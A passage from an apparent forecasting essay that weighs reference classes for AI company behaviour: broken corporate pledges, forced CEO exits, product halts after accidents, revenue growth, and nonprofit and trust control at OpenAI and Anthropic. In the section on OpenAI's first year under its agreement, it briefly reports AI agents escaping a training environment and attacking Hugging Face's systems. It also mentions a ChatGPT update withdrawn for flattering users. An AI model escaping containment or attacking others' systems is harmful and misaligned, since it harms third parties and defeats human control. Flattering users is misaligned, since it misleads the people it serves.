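| Count every disappeared target as broken | 633 of 1,041, or 61% |

The lowest figure suits a question that resolves yes only if the company shows publicly that it kept its promise. All three figures are probably too high for a safety promise that would require an AI company to give up a product launch, because firms chose these targets themselves, and those that found it hardest to cut emissions did worse. In the energy sector, about 39% of targets disappeared.

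Firms also faced few consequences for failing. Only three of the 88 admitted failures reached the news, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant average effect on share prices, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Shares in the two firms whose failures made headlines, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, did fall by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to expectations in the days around the article. Two cases are weak evidence that news coverage lowers share prices, but journalists follow AI companies much more closely than they follow most firms' emissions, so an AI company would find it harder to let a promise lapse unnoticed.

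Promises with distant deadlines are less useful for forecasting the coming year. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, report that 63% of 1,972 large companies had pledged by 2024 to reach net zero emissions, mostly by 2050. They found little sign of large or immediate cuts after a pledge. Some of the more demanding management practices improved, but often the improvement began before the pledge. Staff and money already assigned to a commitment are therefore better evidence for a forecaster than its announcement.

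### Forcing out a chief executive

Boards rarely announce that they have fired a chief executive, so researchers must infer it. The research firm exechange scores each chief executive's departure from the 3,000 largest American listed companies on a scale from 0 to 10. It gives a point for each of nine signs, such as short notice, a short tenure or a weak share price, and a full 10 if the company openly pushes the executive out. It counts a score of 8 or more as a forced exit, and *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) classifies about 33% of 2,705 departures between 2017 and 2025 as forced.

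Across 27,000 company-years (3,000 firms over nine years), chief executives left in about 10% and were forced out in about 3.3%. The rate of forced departures was 1.6% in 2017, when exechange counted 48 cases, and 4.5% in 2024, when it counted 134.

| Firms and period | Kind of departure | Rate per company-year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 largest US listed firms, 2017–2025 (exechange) | Forced, by score | 3.3% |
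| Same firms and years | Alleged misconduct | 0.16% |
| S&P 500, 2018 (The Conference Board) | Judged non-voluntary | 2.4% |
| S&P 500, 2013–2018 (The Conference Board) | Personal conduct | about 0.2% |

The last two rows use counts from The Conference Board's *CEO Succession Practices* (2019), which reports 12 non-voluntary CEO departures in 2018 among the 500 large firms in the index, a level not seen in almost two decades. Five of them followed allegations connected with the #MeToo movement, whereas only one departure in the previous five years had been about personal conduct. The two sources agree fairly well on how rare such cases are, though both include 2018, an exceptional year.

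They agree less well on what "forced" means, and academic researchers have the same trouble. In *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021) compared three datasets used in earlier studies and found that their codings of dismissals correlated at only 0.43 to 0.62. Some studies had assumed that anyone who left before 65, or who didn't keep a seat on the board, had been dismissed. Gentry and colleagues sorted departures into eight categories and published a short account of each departure so that others can recode them. If a forecaster starts from a rate of 3.3%, a different but reasonable definition might move it to 2% or 5%.

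Good results protect chief executives less than one might expect. Earlier research generally found that firms in the worst tenth by performance were only 2 to 6 percentage points more likely to force out their chief executive in a given year than firms in the best tenth. The gap has recently narrowed for all departures, forced or not. OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025) reports that the departure rate among S&P 500 firms in the bottom quarter by shareholder return fell from 18% in 2024 to 14% in 2025, while the rate among the rest rose from 7% to 12%. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) also reports that rise. In technology, media and telecommunications, Spencer Stuart counted 33 new chief executives in 2025, up from 18 the year before. Most of these were planned successions, so the figures would need adjusting before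 being used to forecast dismissals.

Founders run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the best-known figures for how often founders are replaced are much higher than the rate for chief executives of listed firms. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, which works out at about 21% a year, and most of them had stepped down unwillingly. But these were young firms whose investors often wanted a more experienced manager. Founders who still run their company after it has grown to thousands of employees have already passed that stage, so the rate for listed firms seems a better starting point.

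AI companies have so far behaved about as this class predicts, although the record is very short. OpenAI since 2015, Anthropic since 2021 and DeepMind since Google bought it in 2014 have together had roughly 30 company-years and one forced departure, Sam Altman's in November 2023. That is also 3.3% a year, but the match is largely luck, because one case in 30 gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 17%.

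### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the chipmaker whose processors most AI companies use, and returned less than two weeks later. Huang, a founder who had led the company since 1993, resigned amid reports of alleged affairs, including one with a woman suspected of being a Chinese intelligence operative. President Trump publicly called for his return on 22 November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him the next day. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

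In its own statement, Nvidia said the vote was unanimous and followed discussions with Huang that satisfied the board about his candour. It also said the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him.

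On these facts, "Will Huang cease to be chief executive at any time in November?" resolves yes, and "Will someone else be chief executive on 30 November?" resolves no. "Will the board remove Huang?" is harder to resolve because he resigned and outsiders can't tell whether the directors would otherwise have dismissed him.

exechange's rule would probably not count it as forced either. At 63, Huang was slightly older than the average retiring chief executive in its data. He had served for more than three decades, and Nvidia's shares had risen enormously in that time. He therefore couldn't have earned the points for unusual age, short tenure or a weak share price, which leaves a maximum of six unless the board openly pushed him out. The scoring was built around executives who are failing at their jobs, and it is likely to miss successful founders who leave over something else. Those may be the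 departures that matter most at AI companies.

Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985 after losing a power struggle and came back in 1997, while Altman returned within days. These returns are famous because they are unusual, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. Exechange and Gentry's database both classify why chief executives left, which doesn't show how often they return. Altman's and Huang's companies were both doing extremely well, and powerful people wanted them back at once. If a successful founder abruptly leaves an AI company, a reasonable estimate of the chance of a return within a month is perhaps 10% to 30%, well above the rate for ordinary executives, but that range is a judgement from a few cases.

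It is also unusual for a head of state to ask a company to rehire someone, or for directors to consult officials about whether they may. Both happened here because Nvidia's chips matter to national security, as the most capable AI models increasingly do. A reference class of retailers, banks and carmakers contains almost no cases in which a government had a say in who ran the company.

### Halting after an accident

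Companies stop using dangerous products, but often only after a regulator orders them to. In the table below, a halt is voluntary if the company acted before any authority with power over that activity required it to.

| Halt | What led to it | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | Two crashes killed 346 people | Regulators, starting with China's; the American order came two days later |
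| Alaska Airlines' 737 MAX 9s, January 2024 | A panel blew out of one in flight | The airline that night; the American regulator the next day |
| Uber's self-driving tests, March 2018 | A test car killed a pedestrian | Uber within a day; Arizona's governor a week later |
| Cruise's driverless taxis, October 2023 | A taxi dragged an injured pedestrian | California; two days later Cruise stopped in other states too |
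| Waymo's freeway rides, November 2026 | Cars entered a construction closure | California; Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide |

The first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people but did not lead to a grounding. Boeing defended the aircraft, and still expressed full confidence in it two days after the second crash. By the time Boeing recommended a worldwide grounding, China and Europe had already grounded the plane and the US regulator was about to. US airlines could not fly it again until November 2020. Boeing also stopped building the plane for several months in 2020. This was technically voluntary, but by then Boeing had hundreds of finished aircraft that it wasn't allowed to deliver.

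Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, both extended a halt beyond the state that had ordered it. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) describes Waymo's pause as its second of the year on freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries, and its cars kept running on city streets. Whether such a halt counts as voluntary depends on the question being forecast. No one had ordered Waymo off freeways in Arizona, but a company that has just lost permission in its largest market has strong reasons to look careful elsewhere.

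Uber and Alaska Airlines acted before they were ordered to. Both had little to lose by halting compared with the risk of a second accident. Uber's self-driving cars were still experimental and earned almost nothing, and Alaska could expect the regulator to ground the planes anyway.

These five cases can't provide a base rate for halts, because all of them are halts. A list of every fatal crash of a new airliner model in its first five years could provide one, and it would include the October 2018 crash, which was not followed by a halt. A forecaster should also not treat a halt and a change of leadership as independent. Boeing's board removed its chief executive nine months after the grounding, and Cruise's chief executive resigned less than a month after its taxis stopped.

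AI companies have halted released products in much the same way. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users mocked its historically inaccurate images. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the new version flattered users excessively. Nobody ordered either halt, and both companies could keep selling their other products. Given this record, a forecaster could be fairly confident that an AI company will withdraw a feature that embarrasses it in public, provided the feature isn't a large source of revenue.

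The pressures that made Boeing and Cruise halt after accidents are mostly absent while a model is still in training, so a forecaster who used the rate of such halts as a base rate would probably overestimate the chance of a training pause.

### Sales growth

According to the filing for its share offering, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it in the third quarter. Revenue in that quarter rose more than twelvefold from a year earlier, which implies revenue of about $1.4 billion at most in the third quarter of 2025.

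Forecasters who take an outside view of a company's growth usually group firms by size. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, describes a well-known version by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, who divided companies in the S&P 1500 from 1994 to 2014 into ten equal groups by inflation-adjusted sales, with a further group for the top 1%. The forecaster finds the company's group and looks up how fast its members grew.

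The growth rates below, taken from each company's annual results, show how far off forecasts based on established firms' sales would have been in late 2025. Each forecast multiplies $1.4 billion by one plus the company's growth rate.

| Company and year | Growth in annual revenue | Implied forecast for Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart, year to January 2025 | 5% | $1.5 billion |
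| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 15% | $1.6 billion |
| Nvidia, year to January 2025 | 114% | $3.0 billion |
| Moderna, 2021 | about 2,200% | about $32 billion |

The true figure was $17.0 billion. Nvidia grew faster that year than almost any company of its size ever had, but a forecast based on its growth is still less than a fifth of the true figure.

Size helps predict growth mainly because large firms are usually mature. Walmart already sells to most of the households it could reach, so it can't grow much faster than their spending. Anthropic reached the revenue of a mature firm while most of its potential customers were still deciding how much to use AI and its product was improving every few months. It also outgrew its initial size group during the forecast period. At its third-quarter pace, annual revenue went from under $6 billion to $68 billion in twelve months.

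A class based on earlier growth would have done better. Theising tested ways of choosing similar firms on data for 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019, and found that past sales growth and past operating margins were among the most useful characteristics. But Theising requires a reference class to have at least 20 firms, and it would be hard to find 20 companies whose quarterly sales had ever grown twelvefold in a year from a starting point of more than a billion dollars.

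Moderna is one of the few firms that grew as fast. Its revenue went from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021 because of its COVID-19 vaccine, stayed near that level for another year, and fell to $3.2 billion by 2024. Demand for AI doesn't depend on a pandemic, so there is no particular reason to expect AI companies' revenue to collapse in the same way. Still, the example suggests that a forecaster who abandons the large-firm class should widen her range in both directions rather than just extrapolate recent growth.

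The large-firm class becomes more relevant as a company grows. Another twelvefold increase would give Anthropic about $204 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2027, an annual pace of more than $800 billion, which is above Walmart's revenue. Growth has to slow well before revenue reaches the limit of what customers can spend, but growth rates at Walmart and Microsoft are of very little help in predicting when.

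### Where ordinary firms are a good guide

Competition makes AI companies behave more like other firms. If a rival can release a similar model within weeks, a company that waits for extra safety tests may lose customers, just as a chemical firm that spent more on clean-up had higher costs than one that didn't. In that case, the record of Responsible Care is a reasonable warning about rules that no outsider enforces. It is a weaker guide to rules that customers want, such as data protection rules, because a company can gain business by following them.

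Investors have a similar effect, and a share listing makes the comparison closer. An American listed company must report its chief executive's departure within four business days, though it need not give a reason. This rule has long applied to Google's parent company, and it has applied to Anthropic since it listed. It doesn't apply to OpenAI, which is still private, although OpenAI could hardly hide such a departure. Because shareholders can sell at any moment, directors also have a reason to act quickly when a chief executive loses shareholders' confidence. This pressure leads to most of the forced departures that exechange counts.

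Ordinary firms are also a better guide to what happens to a product after release than before. Passengers, journalists and regulators can see an aircraft crash or a taxi block a road, and they can penalise the company for it. The same penalties are unlikely to deter a company from skipping an internal test on a model it hasn't released.

Ordinary firms are a poor guide when someone other than managers, customers and shareholders can decide the outcome. Huang's return shows that a government may take part in a decision that boards normally make alone. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has both a legal duty to a mission and an interest in the value of the business. Few of the 3,000 companies in exechange's data have anyone in that position.

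## What nonprofits, public benefit corporations and trusts predict

Nonprofits and trusts have controlled businesses for more than a century, so a forecaster can look up what usually happens under these arrangements. Their legal control tends to last, and public officials sometimes defend it. But that control is much weaker evidence about how a company will behave, because a nonprofit or trust with the power to overrule managers may never try to use it, or may try and fail.

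### Who appoints whom at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a tax-exempt charity whose directors chose their own successors. A charity can't sell shares, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that investors could earn at most a hundred times what they put in and that the charity's board still oversaw everything. Investors could not vote to remove a director.

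Since 28 October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with no cap on profits. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them. It held about 26% of the shares at the time of the change, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors. The elected attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the Foundation as a charity, so they have a say in its affairs that they don't have at an ordinary firm.

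In practice the two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, finds that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation voted on dismissing the company's board, most of its directors would be voting on their own dismissal. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and his *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) explains how the charity has begun to use the resources it gained from the restructuring.

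### Who appoints whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but only shareholders can sue over how its directors balance profit against the public purpose, and courts seldom second-guess the directors' choices. The legal form therefore allows directors to put safety first but does not require them to. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in 2023 for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects directors through a special class of stock, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

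The trust was slow to use this power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charter as it stood in 2024, dates the right to elect three of the five directors to November 2024. The trust's appointees didn't become a majority until 14 April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control*). Anthropic confirmed in its announcement that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board".

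That majority lasted only about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found his seat still empty in early October. The trust had chosen three of the six directors then sitting, and the chief executive could break ties. The question "Does the trust control a majority of the board?" would have resolved yes that summer only if the empty seat counted as the trust's.

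Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share offering, keeps the trust's right to elect and remove a majority of the board. That majority is now four of seven directors, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote through a single share. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, adds that directors would serve staggered three-year terms after that, which makes a hostile takeover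 harder.

The trust has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily operations, according to the filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If the trustees wanted Anthropic to pause a training run, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who agreed.

Whether shareholders can override the trust is harder to establish, partly because the rules have changed. In 2023 Anthropic said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The 2024 charter gave the numbers. From November 2025, a change would need three quarters of the board and one of the following:

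- 85% of the general voting power;
- 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the shares from the first major funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares.

Before that date, 75% of the voting power was enough, or simple majorities of the same three groups.

As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. But loops found no override in the charter as Anthropic amended it in September. That version requires the trust's consent even to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock. Loops inferred that any remaining override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The filing's cover is consistent with this. It describes a class of employee stock that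 votes only on "certain limited matters", but doesn't list those matters.

Outside investors look much weaker than they did in 2024. They can't win a general vote against a united group of founders. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares normally carry no vote. A forecaster who expects a challenge to the trust should look for a dispute with the founders.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
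|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors | The Foundation elects all of them | The trust elects four; a general vote, which the founders dominate, elects three |
| Who chooses the controlling body | Its existing directors | Its existing trustees |
| Controlling body's financial stake | About 26% in October 2025 | None |
| Who can take the controlling body to court | Attorneys general, its own directors | The company, large long-term shareholders |

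The last row matters for forecasting because, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out, shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company but presumably won't sue trustees who let it do something profitable and unsafe.

### How long mission control lasts

American hospitals are the largest group of nonprofits that have turned into businesses. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha identified 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status between 2003 and 2010 (*JAMA*, 2014). Roughly 4,000 hospitals could have converted, or 2,900 excluding those run by state and local governments, so an average of between 0.7% and 1% converted each year.

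Hospitals often convert to for-profit status because they can't raise enough money for buildings and equipment as charities. OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale, so a conversion rate of 1% would have been far too low for it in 2024. A better class would contain only nonprofits whose managers had already proposed a conversion. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers are close to such a class.

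The national association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers began to admit for-profit companies in 1994. Insurers in 14 states, some of them nonprofits and some owned by their policyholders, eventually became part of one listed company, now called Elevance Health. Insurance commissioners rejected proposed conversions in Kansas in 2002, Maryland in 2003 and Washington state in 2004, and North Carolina's insurer withdrew its proposal in 2003. On this rough count, four of 18 proposed conversions failed, or 22%. The true share is probably higher, because managers may have dropped other proposals before they became public.

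Officials also changed the terms of conversions they allowed. Blue Cross of California moved much of its business into a for-profit subsidiary in 1993 and sold part of the subsidiary to the public, at first without giving a comparable sum to charity. After pressure from regulators and consumer groups, the final conversion in 1996 endowed two health foundations with more than $3 billion. The foundations received the money and gave up running the insurer, as is usual in such conversions.

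There is no comparable count for attorneys general, who review hospital sales state by state under different laws. They typically approve a sale with conditions, which can be strict enough to make the buyer withdraw. In 2015 California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, approved the sale of six Catholic hospitals to Prime Healthcare on terms that included keeping most of them open for ten years, and Prime withdrew. A forecaster who asks only whether an official will "block" a deal may miss such cases. Attorneys general can also act against the controlling body. When the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, tried to sell the company in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, and the trust abandoned it.

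Mission-driven owners have kept control of companies longest in northern Europe. Denmark has more than a thousand industrial foundations, which are self-governing bodies that own businesses and usually give some of the profits to charity. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s. In a widely quoted result, the economist Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and several colleagues found that a foundation-owned company has about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies.

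| Class | Event | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2003–2010 | Conversion to for-profit | 0.7–1% per year |
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield proposals, 1990s to 2004 | Rejection or withdrawal | 4 of 18, or 22% |
| Danish foundation-owned companies | End of the company | about 1.3% per year |
| Other Danish companies | End of the company | about 5.6% per year |

The last two rows convert the 40-year figures into constant annual rates. These rates overstate what foundations achieve, because founders usually hand a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded. The rates also count only the deaths of companies, so they miss cases where a foundation loses control of a company that survives.

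These foundations are only partly comparable to the AI companies. A Danish founder can't normally take the gift back, and a public authority supervises the foundation. Thomsen and his colleagues also found that foundation-owned companies borrow less than others, so they depend less on outsiders' money. Anthropic had about $900 billion of contractual commitments when it listed, by Zinner's account, of which $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September 2026. The roughly $117 billion it raised can cover that first year, but not the rest.

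Like a Danish foundation, OpenAI's Foundation owns a large stake in the company. The comparison is weaker for board membership, because OpenAI's two boards overlap, and the research reviewed in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that foundations resist commercial pressure better when their directors are separate from the company's management. The same research suggests that foundations do well when their directors think of themselves as owners. The chapter argues that Anthropic's trustees probably won't think this way because they serve one-year terms, although those terms can be renewed without limit.

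### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory of why companies lose their social commitments even when most shareholders share them. They call the process amoral drift.

Suppose a company has a million shares, each with a different owner. Polluting a river would raise the company's value by $10 a share but do $50 million of harm to other people. Each owner counts a dollar of harm to strangers as half as bad as losing a dollar themselves. A single owner of the whole company with the same values would gain $10 million, count the harm as $25 million, and refuse.

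A bidder who plans to pollute the river after taking control offers each owner an extra $10 a share. Each owner knows that one share will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds. If the chance that it will is one in ten million, an owner feels responsible for one ten-millionth of the $25 million harm, or $2.50. That is less than $10, so the owner sells. The others reason the same way, and the bidder wins control of a company whose owners would all have preferred to keep the river clean.

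The directors can foresee this. To keep their jobs, they start polluting before any bidder appears, so that nobody can profit by replacing them. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, which gives them a reason to pollute even without the threat of a takeover.

Hart and Zingales suggest that founders can resist a takeover by writing the commitment into the charter, giving some shares more votes than others, or putting a foundation-style board in charge. Anthropic has done some version of all three. The takeover in the example can't happen there, because a hostile bidder who bought every share on the market still couldn't elect a majority of the board. It also can't happen at OpenAI while the Foundation appoints the directors.

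*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these defences target the wrong people. The companies took power from shareholders but gave large stakes in future profits to others they depend on, mainly scarce researchers and suppliers of computing power. The chapter calls them superstakeholders. They don't need votes to influence the company, because they can leave or stop supplying it.

This seems to describe the AI companies better than the original theory does. Five of the seven firms that bought shares privately alongside Anthropic's listing already sell it chips or computing capacity, and they have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent. Zinner rightly cautions that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. There is much more direct evidence at OpenAI.

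### Altman's removal and return

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the charity's six directors made the decision: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

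Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors. But on Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

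The employees had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. That fits the superstakeholder account. But many of them also admired Altman, and the board never gave them a detailed explanation, so we can't tell from this episode how much the money mattered. A board that presented well-documented evidence of misconduct might have kept more of its staff.

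Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a useful contrast. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the company's votes. In May 2025, after the share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, the company announced that its chief executive would leave. In October the chair and six other directors said they would leave too, because they could not agree with the foundation about the board's future. The foundation's chair became the company's chair the following month and was not forced out afterward.

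The two controlling bodies had similar legal power, but Novo Nordisk's acted for commercial reasons against managers who had disappointed investors, and no rival was offering to hire the whole workforce. A removal is probably more likely to last when the company is doing badly, and a nonprofit or trust may well have to act on its mission while the company is doing very well. Thomsen and his colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often than other companies. A forecaster who starts from the rate of forced departures at ordinary firms therefore shouldn't raise it merely because a mission-minded body appoints the board.

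### The attempt to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its parent charity would no longer control. The charity would have received shares and spent the proceeds on causes such as health and education, much like the foundations created by the Blue Cross conversions. Investors wanted the change, and a funding round of up to $40 billion, which SoftBank led in March 2025, could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

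Elon Musk, an early donor who was already suing OpenAI, opposed the plan, as did former employees, charities and academics who wrote to the attorneys general. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI withdrew the part of the plan that would have ended the charity's control. Taylor said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

The attorneys general allowed the rest to go ahead in October, with conditions. The Foundation keeps the right to appoint the company's directors. Those directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security issues. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to hold back a model. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a further condition in the memorandum with California, which gave the Foundation a year to appoint another director who doesn't sit on the company's board.

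A forecaster using the Blue Cross record in January 2025 would have given OpenAI's restructuring plan about one chance in five of failing outright, and would have expected officials to win concessions in return for approval. That would have been a good forecast, but hard to score without careful wording. The question "Will OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2025?" could resolve yes, because its investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on profits, or no, because a charity still controls it. The investors got most of what they wanted from the restructuring, and SoftBank paid in full.

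A crude estimate of the yearly chance that the Foundation loses control can start from OpenAI's own history. Its managers made one serious attempt to end that control in about ten years, which suggests a 10% chance of an attempt each year. About four in five of the Blue Cross proposals succeeded, but OpenAI's attempt failed, and the attorneys general now have a written agreement to enforce. Halving the success rate to 40% for those reasons gives a 4% chance of losing control each year. That is several times the rate for hospitals, which seems right for a company under so much pressure to raise money, but it rests on a single attempt and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. One person interviewed by Fortune wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make it harder to list at a good price. Such a request would be a reason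 to raise the estimate sharply.

### The first year under the agreement

OpenAI met the condition about the new director. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on AI standards for the US government. He also joined the safety committee and attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, which he left in 2024.

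*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. It suggests the appointment may have been a public relations move, because it came soon after an embarrassing incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That may be right, but OpenAI had to appoint somebody by late October anyway. The incident may have affected whom the Foundation chose and when.

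The scorecard's other findings are less favourable to OpenAI. Two finance executives joined both boards in July, so the two boards still overlap almost completely. OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, and it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed dangerous capabilities, shortly before the Hugging Face incident. California's attorney general has begun investigating the incident. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all hold shares.

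Early opponents of the arrangement wrote the scorecard, so a forecaster should rely more on its facts than on its grades. OpenAI kept a promise that had a date, that anyone could check and that a state official could enforce. The agreement also requires the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and resources, but outsiders still dispute whether it has, because nobody defined "enough". One year at one company is weak evidence that specific, enforceable conditions are met more reliably than vague ones, but the chemical and nuclear industries' experience with self-regulation supports the same conclusion. A forecast of 90% or more seems reasonable for a condition that is dated, publicly checkable and enforceable by the state. For a vague condition, the legal structure gives little reason to depart from the rate for ordinary firms.

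### Whether the structures change what companies do

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, a conventional corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether legal structure affects conduct at all. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest, because building AI costs so much that every company has to keep raising money however it arranges its board.

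If that is right, a forecaster can ignore the nonprofit and the trust and treat all three as ordinary firms. Much of the record supports this. Altman returned within five days, OpenAI's investors removed the cap on their profits, and Anthropic's trust left a seat empty for months before a $1.5 trillion listing. Mowshowitz, who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its trustees in late 2026 include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the head of a national security think tank.

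But "any" tension is too strong. In 2025 OpenAI's managers and investors wanted to end the charity's control, and they failed because OpenAI had begun as a charity, which gave two attorneys general authority over it. Google's managers could have reorganised Google DeepMind without asking either official. The structure changed who controls OpenAI, who sits on the Foundation's board and what the company must tell state officials. It has not visibly changed which models OpenAI trains or when it releases them, though outsiders would probably not know if the safety committee had delayed a model.

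The comparison also has a selection problem. Only companies that have raised tens of billions of dollars can be leading AI developers, so the sample leaves out organisations whose structures led them to refuse the money. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes capable models but doesn't compete at the frontier. Because all three companies in the comparison accepted the money, comparing them can't show how structure affects the decision to accept it.

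A forecaster can use both findings by asking how much a decision would cost the company and who could enforce it. For a question about the structure itself, such as whether the Foundation will still appoint OpenAI's board in a year, the nonprofit and foundation classes deserve most of the weight. For a question about delaying a profitable model, ordinary firms are the better starting point, with a small increase in the probability of a delay because someone at OpenAI or Anthropic has the formal power to insist on one. The size of that increase is a matter of judgement, since there is no public case of the Foundation or the trust using that power to stop a release.

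## What weapons programmes and research institutes predict

Ordinary firms rarely give up a dangerous technology before it has hurt anyone. But some governments have abandoned weapons they were trying to build, and some scientists have suspended experiments because they feared accidents. There are far fewer of these cases than of dismissed chief executives, and they are less well documented. They still provide some evidence about whether a company will stop work on a technology as a precaution and whether a government will step in, while corporate cases provide little evidence about either.

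### States that gave up nuclear weapons

The best counts concern nuclear weapons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, found 31 states known to have at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons that they could deliver. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) puts Bleek's findings into a year-by-year dataset with three active stages:

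- a state is considering nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether to acquire them, or if it builds up relevant capabilities without a dedicated programme;
- it is pursuing them if it has an active programme to acquire them or to be able to build them at short notice;
- it possesses them if it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver.

A test explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to count as possessing nuclear weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but had no deliverable weapon until the late 1980s. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine don't count as possessors, because they never had operational control of the weapons the Soviet Union left on their territory.

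Almost every state that considered or pursued nuclear weapons without acquiring them has stopped, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. The recent exceptions are Iran, which has pursued them, and Syria, which has considered them. South Africa is the only state to have dismantled its whole arsenal. The rates below are calculated by subtraction. The table includes the third row because another published summary of Bleek's paper gives the number of states that launched programmes as 16.

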